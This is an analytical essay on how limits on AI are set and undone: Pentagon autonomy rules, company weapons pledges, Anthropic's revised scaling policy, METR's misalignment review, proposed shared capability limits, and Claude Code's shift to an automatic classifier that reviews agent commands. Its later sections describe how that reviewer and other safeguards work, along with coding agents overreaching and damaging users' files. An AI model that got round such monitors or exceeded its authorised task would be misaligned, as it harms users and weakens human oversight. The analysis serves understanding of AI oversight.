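On 5 June 2026, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive again and ordered annual reviews after that, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The deadline passed in early September, and no reliable public report shows that the Pentagon has issued a new text, so the 2023 version appears to remain in force. Annual reviews could keep the directive up to date with the technology, but they also give officials who find it inconvenient a regular chance to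 loosen it.

Researchers disagree about what the update should cover. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that targeting software can select and engage targets in exactly the directive's sense, so the directive should treat the software as a weapon system, as well as the drone or missile it commands. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* would tighten the existing terms instead. The CSIS proposal fits Maven's history better, because the important decisions have moved into software. But it would still leave out a system whose operator approves every suggestion without checking it. CSIS also wants the military to experiment with autonomy sooner, and warns that Russia is already doing so.

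The Pentagon has more to lose from a slow review than it did in 2012. Its group for autonomous warfare started in late 2025 with $225 million, and the budget request for 2027 was about $54 billion. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported the announcement of a dedicated command in September. A memo in December set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

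Congress could write part of the directive into law, which the Pentagon could not change on its own. The Senate's draft of the annual defense bill would forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", the directive's vaguest phrase, which the draft does not define. The draft would also make some of the directive's testing rules law. It includes an amendment on human authority over lethal force, which O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) describe in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that, as of mid-October, the Senate draft had passed only in committee, while the House had passed its own version.

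### Weapons pledges by Google and OpenAI

Google worked on Maven's early video software. When its staff learned the details, about 4,000 signed a petition against the contract and a dozen resigned, according to Best Practice AI's *The US Department of Defense aims at increasing drone effectiveness*. Google announced that it would not renew the contract, which ended in March 2019.

In June 2018 Google also published AI principles, promising not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms, though it would keep working with the military in other areas. The pledge seems to have had some effect. That October, Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying in part that it could not be sure the work would fit its principles.

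Google removed the list of banned uses on 4 February 2025. Two of its executives argued that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies sharing their values should work with governments on national security. This is a respectable argument, but Google could have made it in 2018. By 2025 the military market for AI was much larger and Google's competitors were selling to it. The bans had at first meant losing only one video contract, a small sacrifice for peace with the staff, but now they closed off a whole line of business.

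OpenAI removed its ban on military use more quietly. Until January 2024, its usage policy forbade "military and warfare" uses. The company then rewrote the policy without those words, presenting the new text as clearer, and journalists noticed the omission. OpenAI kept its ban on using its services to develop weapons or injure people, and said it wanted to permit national security work such as cyber defence. The old policy had excluded a good deal of harmless work, arguably even a navy's payroll. The scope of the remaining ban depends on what counts as using a weapon, so it might or might not cover software that ranks targets for an officer.

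Both changes count as *openly lifted*, although OpenAI's only just qualifies. Each company could remove its own promise without anyone else's consent.

### Anthropic's contract limits

Anthropic put its limits in its contract terms. It had loosened those terms for national security work but still prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for "mass surveillance of Americans", according to the court opinion summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Neither term prohibited using Claude for targeting as long as people made the decisions.

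In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and demanded that the company accept this language within three days. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The same month, it dropped a promise to pause its own AI development under certain conditions. It did not need anyone else's agreement to drop that promise.

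On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared the use of Claude in the department's systems a significant supply-chain risk. The department then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The decision also affected contractors who used Claude in the department's systems.

Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. In August, a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer recounts in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion two to one. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude posed a security risk covered by a 2018 procurement law.

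On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. The company also says Hegseth did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The exclusion stands until the full court takes the case. The petition was apparently still undecided on 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably take it.

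### Who should limit lawful military use

The government's first argument is about accountability. Voters choose the president, Congress makes the law, and commanders answer for what their forces do, but a software company answers to none of these people. NSPM-11 describes an unbroken chain from the democratic process down to the troops, and a supplier with a veto would break it. The government's second argument is that a company able to block, weaken or alter a system that soldiers depend on might do so during an operation. The appeals court accepted that Anthropic's influence over its models was a security risk. CSIS similarly argues that battlefield software in general should no more belong to a private company than the nuclear arsenal should.

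In a public statement in February, Amodei gave two main reasons for refusing. The first was that current models are not reliable enough to run weapons without human control, so the limit protects soldiers and civilians from a faulty product. The second was that the law has not caught up with surveillance. The government can lawfully buy records of Americans' movements and browsing, and AI can assemble them into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. The company's lawyers make a broader argument, reported in Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, that if the ruling stands, the government can punish American companies for turning down the Pentagon's demands.

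The government has a strong case against interference by suppliers, because no military should depend on a system that its maker can switch off during a battle. But a company can give up that ability and still refuse to sell its product for certain uses. A contract could bar the supplier from disabling or changing a delivered model without permission, and also prohibit the model's use in autonomous weapons. If the two sides disagreed about a use, a court or an arbitrator could settle the dispute afterwards.

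The argument from accountability would be stronger if public law set clear limits. The law of war applies to every weapon, but the main US rule on autonomous weapons is a directive that the Pentagon can waive or rewrite. Under an "any lawful use" clause, the Pentagon therefore controls much of what counts as permitted. The pending defense bill would do more to answer Anthropic's objection than the designation has, because elected legislators would set the limit and the Pentagon could not remove it.

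NSPM-11, by contrast, told agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), reads this as aimed at AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. Agencies may grant exceptions for up to a year and must report each one to the president's advisers. A supplier's limit can survive for a time if the military badly needs the product, but the exception expires unless renewed.

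### Human control of nuclear launch

On 16 November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the two countries' first joint statement of this kind. It was not a treaty and included no inspections or penalties.

The statement probably required very little change from either side. The United States had already announced in 2022 that it would keep a person involved in every action critical to informing or carrying out a president's nuclear decision. As Downs and colleagues argued about treaties, states easily keep promises to do what they already intended. The 2022 commitment went further than the joint statement, which covers the decision but not the warning systems and analysis behind it. If software wrongly reported an incoming attack, a president might have only minutes to question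 the report, and a launch order based on it would still comply with the joint statement.

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement. China said only that the two countries should keep AI under human control. The agreement Bessent described would cover far more than nuclear weapons, and it is hard to reconcile with an American directive that lets officials approve weapons that select their own targets. Without a shared text, neither government can easily accuse the other of breaking the agreement.

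### Who could undo each limit

| Limit | Who could remove it | If nobody acted | Could outsiders see a breach? | Cost of keeping it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09: senior review | The Pentagon, whose deputy secretary can also waive it | It stayed, but would expire at the end of its term | No, the Pentagon rarely discusses reviews | Slower fielding of weapons | Never tested, on the public record |
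| Google's weapons pledge | Google | It stayed | Partly, through staff and published contracts | Lost military business | Openly lifted |
| OpenAI's military ban | OpenAI | It stayed | Partly, as above | Lost military business | Openly lifted |
| Anthropic's contract limits | Anthropic and the Pentagon together | They stayed | Barely, because much military use is secret | Exclusion from Pentagon work | Refused-and-held, for Claude only |
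| US–China statement on nuclear launch | Either government | It stood | No | Little so far | Never tested |

The Pentagon could not remove Anthropic's limits by itself, and no public evidence suggests that it used Claude for either prohibited purpose. But it could stop buying Claude and look for a supplier that accepted its terms. The contract therefore limited how the US military could use Claude, but not what it could do with other companies' AI. Other suppliers have now seen what can happen to a company that refuses the Pentagon's terms. If the designation survives in court, fewer of them are likely to ask for such limits or refuse to drop them.

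## AI companies' promises to stop or slow down

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise it had made in 2023 to stop training or releasing more powerful models whenever its safety measures fell behind. The same day, the Pentagon gave the company three days to drop its contract limits. No one outside Anthropic could remove the promise or make the company keep it.

A promise to stop or slow down restrains a developer rather than a single AI system. It still affects how much authority AI gets, because a company that keeps its promise must withhold a more capable model from customers and from its own research until the safeguards are ready.

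### The 2023 design

Anthropic's promise, the Responsible Scaling Policy (2023), covered catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that an AI model directly caused and that would not have happened without it. The company borrowed the idea of biosafety levels, under which laboratories handle more dangerous germs with stricter precautions.

Anthropic placed its models of the time at AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2). A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, or if it showed early signs of being able to replicate itself. Before training such a model further, Anthropic had to protect its *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft by criminals and terrorists. The company could release the model only after experts had tried and failed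 to get dangerous help from it. In the policy, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if the safeguards were not ready.

Testing takes time, so Anthropic aimed for tests that would give a warning at a sixth of the *effective compute* at which a model became dangerous. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods. Anthropic would test a model each time this had grown fourfold. If the tests give a warning at 1 unit and the danger begins at 6, a model tested just below 1 unit shows nothing. The next test comes just below 4 units and gives a warning, so training stops before the model becomes dangerous.

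A footnote in the policy also ruled out treating a model as safer because other companies' models were equally dangerous. The only exception was an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state racing towards imminent global catastrophe. But Anthropic's board could change any part of the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body the company set up to represent the public interest. The only other requirement was to publish the change before it took effect.

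### What the promise produced

Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. They include classifiers, separate models that screen users' requests and the main model's answers for help with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) says the policy made it build them. The company applied the safeguards even when it could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of Anthropic's. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 companies that followed.

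This is fairly good evidence that a voluntary promise can change what a company does, although most of it comes from the company itself. It is weaker evidence that such a promise could stop a release. Anthropic met the ASL-3 requirements at what it calls reasonable cost, and there is no public record of anyone there asking to release a model without meeting them and being refused.

Meanwhile, the company kept revising the policy. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a reason for nearly every change.

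| Version | What Anthropic loosened | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Tests after improvements to a trained model every six months instead of three, and no fixed sixfold buffer | Frequent tests were rushed, and nobody could measure the buffer reliably |
| 2.1, March 2025 | No promise to define the next level's tests before reaching the current level | Dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels |
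| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, so they added little risk |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No unilateral pause | See below |

Some revisions also tightened the policy. Version 2.0 added a threshold for models that speed up AI research, and version 2.1 added one for weapons programmes run by states. But Anthropic loosened other parts around the time it activated ASL-3. It dropped the promise to define the next level two months before the activation, and narrowed the ASL-3 security standard in the same month as the activation.

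Anthropic (2026) admits on its page of policy updates that the 2024 review found one round of tests finished three days late and some basic techniques left out of others. The company judged the risk minimal and concluded that the policy needed more flexibility and better tracking of compliance. Anthropic logs each change against the previous version, much as the refund reviewer compared each request with the current state, so a reader who wants to know how far the policy has moved since 2023 has to add up the changes.

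### Three reasons for removing the pause

Anthropic cited three problems to explain version 3.0, the first of which it called a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the matter, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

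The second was an "anti-regulatory political climate". Anthropic had hoped that governments would act as models crossed its thresholds, but the US federal government mostly had not.

The third was that one company acting alone could hardly meet the requirements for later levels. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable states' top-priority operations was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the later levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

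Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen".

Ambiguity about whether a model is dangerous is a strange reason to remove a pause, because a cautious rule would treat that model as dangerous. Anthropic says it did this with ASL-3. Its complaint was really that uncertain evidence gave it a weak case for asking others to act. The third reason is much stronger, because a company that promises to stop unless it does something impossible has promised to stop, and Anthropic evidently did not want to.

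### What replaced it

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its own commitments keep the ASL-3 protections, but the stricter measures are now mostly recommendations for the industry. The company also publishes a *Risk Report* every three to six months and a *Frontier Safety Roadmap* of goals that it grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments.

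It still promises to delay in two situations:

- Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It then waits until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. Anthropic then waits until its own safeguards are at least as good.

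Neither covers the situation Anthropic expects, in which several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless. Even the covered cases require evidence about rivals' unreleased models, and Anthropic will rarely have that evidence.

Both promises also depend on the definition of "highly capable", which Anthropic revised in April and July 2026. Under version 3.4, of 8 July, a model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or if the rate of progress doubles and AI is probably the cause. If effective compute normally grows 9-fold in a year, doubling the rate would mean 81-fold growth (9 × 9). This version excludes cases where AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down, so overall progress stays steady. The exclusion is defensible because Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway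 acceleration, but it means AI could take over much of the research without triggering either promise.

Other changes tightened the policy in some places and loosened it in others. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and must approve the reviewers. Since July, Anthropic has only had to share fully unredacted reports with 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic also clarified that it may pause whenever it thinks it should, which any company could already do.

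The Roadmap has had at least one success. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), in October 2026 the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards, almost three months early. But that goal fitted the company's commercial plans, so meeting it is little evidence of what Anthropic would do if a goal conflicted with them.

### The charge of a broken promise

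In April the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a persistent critic of AI companies, argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had broken promises other people relied on and had made its later promises harder to believe. The policy had always allowed revision, but Anthropic's staff had often presented it as firm. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher there, once told a sceptic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalled employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to a mast, like Ulysses.

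Mowshowitz did not want Anthropic to pause merely because it had once said it would, and he thanked the company for announcing the change instead of quietly breaking the rule later. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to remove it, but he wanted the company held to account for having published it. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the company had misjudged how governments and competitors would behave, and that the new commitments were more transparent in ways outsiders could verify.

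Critics are right that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause just as its old rules were about to become harder to meet, although no pause was due in February 2026, as far as the public record shows. On 10 February, the company said it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its newest model could do the work of a junior AI researcher. Under the rules then in force, a model that crossed that threshold would have required a formal case that Anthropic had dealt with the risks of the model pursuing goals of its own. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy removed the threshold and kept only a higher one. Anthropic had, however, already begun publishing reports on the same risk without waiting for a model to cross the threshold.

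Williams and Freund were opposed at first but came to be mildly in favour. They point out that the pledge was already conditional, because since version 2.0 an exception had let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival reached a threshold without equivalent safeguards. They had also doubted that the company would ever pause. The burden that came with reaching a threshold gave it a reason to deny that it had reached one, and they thought an honest policy was better than one Anthropic would not follow.

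They also identify what may be the most important change, which is to the default. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors were careless. Now it starts from weaker ones and raises them if competitors are careful or far behind. The exceptions look similar on paper, but when the evidence about rivals is unclear, the new policy leaves the weaker safeguards in place.

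Williams and Freund's preference for honesty is right as far as it goes, since a limit kept in name only would have misled everyone who trusted it. But Anthropic had more choices than keeping the pledge, evading it or dropping it. Williams and Freund themselves suggest minimum staffing for safety goals, or a board vote before the release of any model above a set capability level. Abandoning either commitment would have had some downside for the company.

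### OpenAI's clause about rivals

Since its April 2025 version, OpenAI's equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, has allowed the company to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the release, judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and announce the change. It must also stay more protective than the other developer.

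The last condition is stricter than Anthropic's old exception, but it could still let OpenAI's safeguards fall almost to the level of its weakest competitor's. Suppose two companies have safeguards worth 10 points, and a third releases a dangerous model with safeguards worth 4. If the first two both have such a clause, each may drop to just above 4. The test of overall risk may not prevent this, because a second dangerous model adds less risk once one is freely available. OpenAI has apparently never invoked the clause, so it is unclear how strictly it would apply the conditions.

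### What California and New York add

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires companies that develop the most powerful models and have annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. It also bars them from making materially false statements about how they manage that risk. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and the law protects employees who report serious dangers.

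A company may still rewrite its framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 therefore penalizes a company for ignoring a limit that is still in its framework, but allows it to remove the limit openly. This is an improvement on a promise with no legal force, but it would not have prevented version 3.0.

California's law may not apply to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the best known of the companies' policies. Anthropic describes it as voluntary and meets its legal duties through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic could therefore remove a promise from the policy without changing the text that California enforces, although the law's ban on false statements may cover both documents.

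New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and follows much the same model, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The bill that the legislature first passed in 2025 would also have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version left out this ban. Developers would have had no power to rewrite it.

### METR's outside check

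Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one, or if the report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information a reader would need to judge the risk. On 20 October 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published a review of one part of a report. The review covered the claim that, as of July, there was little risk of catastrophe from *misalignment*, meaning a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend.

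In *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. METR gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. METR also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples missing from the public version.

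This was a useful check, because METR reached a less favorable view than the company did and could publish it. That view also gives a reason to worry about the next model. If the risk is low because models are limited, each gain in capability reduces the margin of safety. The old policy was meant to stop the company when that margin ran out, whereas METR can only warn.

METR also can't publish everything it sees. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up the company's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions mattered, but readers have to trust METR about what the missing evidence showed.

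| Limit | Who could remove it | If nobody acted | Could outsiders see a breach? | Cost of keeping it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: unilateral pause, 2023–2026 | Anthropic's board | It stayed | Partly, through the company's own reports | Falling behind rivals | Openly lifted |
| Anthropic: ASL-3 safeguards | Anthropic's board | They stay | Partly, because outsiders can probe the classifiers | Moderate so far | Never tested |
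| Anthropic: delay in two situations | Anthropic's board | Development continues unless the company finds that one applies | Barely, because it depends on private evidence | Loss of a lead | Never tested |
| OpenAI: safeguards in the Preparedness Framework | OpenAI | They stay | Partly, because OpenAI must announce an adjustment | Falling behind rivals | Never tested |
| California: duty to follow a published framework | The legislature, though a company can rewrite its framework | The duty stays | Partly, through employees and incident reports | Penalties, or slower releases | Never tested, apparently |

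### Can a shared limit solve the competition problem?

On 30 November 2026, nine months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic announced that it would delay its next model by at least six weeks. Accounts differ on what it delayed. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company had pushed back training. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that it had delayed the public release and restricted employees' use of the model. The company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and said it might extend the delay in January.

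No rule required Anthropic to delay, which counts in its favour against those who expected it never to slow down for safety. Its shares rose about 7% when the market opened, so investors did not punish the decision. But a voluntary delay lasts only as long as management wants it to, and losing six weeks is minor compared with an open-ended pause.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation that includes a speed limit on *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI models build more capable successors. According to Nolan, Amodei suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more powerful model may help develop the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own. The shorter period probably reflects how long it thinks it can wait if its competitors don't.

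The same day, OpenAI published a proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, reports that the limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improve. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already suggested a way to measure them. Each company would commit not to cross a common limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI reached a set milestone.

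The suggested measure is *perplexity*, which describes how well a model predicts text. A model's *loss* is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to each piece of text that actually came next. Its perplexity is *e* raised to the loss. A model that always gives the right continuation a probability of one in eight has a loss of about 2.08 and a perplexity of 8, the same as if it were guessing among eight equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would forbid going below a certain value.

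A numerical limit on loss would remove some of the ambiguity that troubled Anthropic, but loss may be the wrong thing to measure. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing Anthropic's own loss figures and offering to work on shared measures. Kaplan pointed out that developers measure loss before *reinforcement learning*, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. A company could stop at the limit, put its money into that later stage, and keep making its models more capable with no change in the measured loss. The milestone for moving past a limit could also be as hard to judge as Anthropic's old thresholds.

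The design does set the right default, since a company that cannot show the required progress stays where it is. It also addresses the strongest argument against the 2023 pledge, because no company falls behind its competitors if they all stop.

Whether all the companies would stop depends on what they want. If they all prefer a joint halt to being ahead, each needs only good evidence that the others have halted, and published measurements with on-site inspections might be enough. If some would rather take the lead, the agreement needs penalties. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, which for now puts OpenAI among the companies that prefer a joint halt. But Google kept its weapons pledge only until the business it ruled out had grown large.

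The more companies a limit depends on, the less likely it is that all of them will keep to it. If six companies each had a 90% chance of keeping to a limit for a year, independently, the chance that all six did would be only 53%. In practice, the first defection would make others more likely, since each company could then cite the same argument that Anthropic used in February. As Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal, companies would adopt the limits individually, so each could presumably withdraw on its own.

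A joint limit therefore solves the competition problem only if someone other than the companies can enforce it. Johnson reports that Amodei has suggested Congress let a federal centre for AI standards decide when a pause is warranted. An American developer could not escape such a decision by revising its own policy. Developers abroad could ignore it, however, and Amodei cites the danger of authoritarian states building powerful AI first as a reason not to stop altogether.

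## Coding agents and the end of approving each command

Anthropic's promise to pause would have applied only a few times in the company's history, whereas its coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask some users for permission hundreds of times a day. Since August 2026, a second AI model has answered most of those requests by default. Anthropic had records of how people used the prompts, so this case provides better evidence than earlier ones of how useful human approval was before the change.

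### What a permission prompt asks

A coding agent connects a language model to tools that read files, edit code and run commands. The user describes a task, the model chooses an action, the program carries it out and returns the result, and this repeats until the model stops. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. In a typical session, the user gave about four instructions. Each instruction led to around 10 actions on average, and sometimes to more than 100. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it.

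A permission prompt interrupts this cycle by showing the user the next command, which runs only if the user approves it. Checking the finished code later is no substitute because, as *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) points out, a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code.

The text of a command may not reveal what it will do. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever code the file contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. In another 31, the user had approved a prompt that gave too little information to judge.

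### How Claude Code stopped asking

| Step | What could run without a person's approval | Reason offered |
|---|---|---|
| Original default | Reading files, but not changing them or running commands | A cautious starting point |
| Allow rules written by users | Any command that matched the rule | Convenience |
| Mode that skips permission checks | Nearly everything | Long tasks could run unattended |
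| Auto mode as an option, March 2026 | Whatever an automatic reviewer let through | Fewer interruptions, with less risk than skipping all checks |
| Auto mode as the default on individual and team plans, 14 August 2026 | The same | The reviewer caught more dangerous commands than people did |
| Auto mode as the default in most Claude apps, announced 22 October 2026 | The same, outside programming too | Automatic checks could replace repeated approvals there too |

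*Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic's March announcement, called the original default "purposefully conservative". But under that default, nobody could start a large task and walk away.

Allow rules removed some interruptions. A narrow rule might let the agent run a project's tests without asking, but many users wrote rules that covered any Python program, which can do almost anything. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one rule for shell commands. It puts the share who allowed every command at 5%, and the share whose rules were nearly as broad at another 43%.

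Users can also click "don't ask again" on a prompt, which turns one answer into a standing permission. After interviewing 18 software practitioners and surveying 115, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Let the Agent Do It?* that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and that designers should not treat them as a stable preference.

The mode that skips permission checks is called "dangerously skip permissions" to discourage its use, and Anthropic recommends it only on isolated machines. By summer 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started in this mode.

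Auto mode was meant to give those users a safer option. In August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Business customers and developers using Anthropic's models through other services still had to turn it on, which Anthropic said would give their administrators time to review the change. Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*, lists auto mode as the starting mode for terminal sessions on every plan. Administrators can turn it off, and organisations with a configuration for US health-privacy law start in manual mode.

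### How the reviewer decides

Auto mode puts each proposed action through a fixed series of checks. It first applies the user's own rules, which can still block a command or require a prompt, but it ignores allow rules broad enough to cover any program. It then allows most read-only actions and most edits to files inside the project folder. The rest, including most shell commands, go to the reviewer, a separate model that Anthropic calls a classifier.

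According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. The software removes the agent's explanations, which might persuade the reviewer to approve an action, and the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker could have planted instructions.

A fast first pass answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a slower second pass considers the same information more carefully. In tests before the March launch, the first pass alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two passes together blocked only 0.4%. In exchange, Anthropic accepted a rise from 6.6% to 17% in the share of real overreaching actions that got through.

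Much of the difficulty is in judging what the user has authorised. If a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (lines of development) and it proposes deleting them from a shared server, the reviewer should block this, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. To clear a block, the user has to name both the action and what makes it dangerous. For example, permission to "force-push", which can overwrite a project's shared history, is not enough unless the user says which branch.

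When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually tries another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, prompts to the user resume. If the reviewer returns no verdict, the action does not run.

Anthropic designed the reviewer never to approve some actions, such as sending private code or passwords to an outside destination. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Organisations can add their own prohibitions.

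A separate check covers deleting a home folder or the root of a disk, and no allow rule can approve a deletion that it detects. In a terminal, the software prompts the user and refuses the deletion if they don't answer within two minutes. The check originally applied even in the mode that skips other permissions, but a later version added a switch to turn it off there. The switch has "even more dangerously" in its name, and Anthropic advises using it only where the user can afford to lose everything. Another setting lets the automatic reviewer decide on these deletions in auto mode.

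### How well people were checking

Users approved 93% of permission prompts in Anthropic's March figures and 97% in its August figures. An approval rate alone is weak evidence of how much attention users pay, because a careful user would also approve 97 of every 100 commands if 97 were safe and wanted.

The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented before starting work. Plans are easier to read than commands and appear less often. But the two rejection rates are only loosely comparable, since rejecting a plan is also the normal way to ask for changes to it.

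Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid professional testers is much better evidence. A research vendor had them work on a coding task in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, but the command never ran.

The testers stopped the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, because the testers caught only six that the reviewer missed.

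People also stopped fewer dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. But 17% is very low, so fatigue within the session explains only part of the failure. The testers may not have understood the commands, or may not have cared about a test environment that held none of their own work. A developer protecting a company's live database would probably do better, though nobody has measured by how much.

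People did far better in an independent experiment with fewer and clearer prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven, such as reading private messages or buying travel insurance, went beyond the assigned tasks. People who reviewed every action individually blocked 59.6% of the seven. When a model handled the routine actions and sent the rest, including all seven that went beyond the tasks, to a person, people blocked 53.9%. The second figure therefore does not measure how well an automatic reviewer would have judged those seven.

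A third group wrote rules in advance and blocked only about 40%. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved most of the overreaching actions when asked. The actions in Yan's study were milder than Anthropic's planted commands, so the percentages are not directly comparable. Still, the results show that individual approval can stop many overreaching actions when there are only 18 decisions, each described in plain language.

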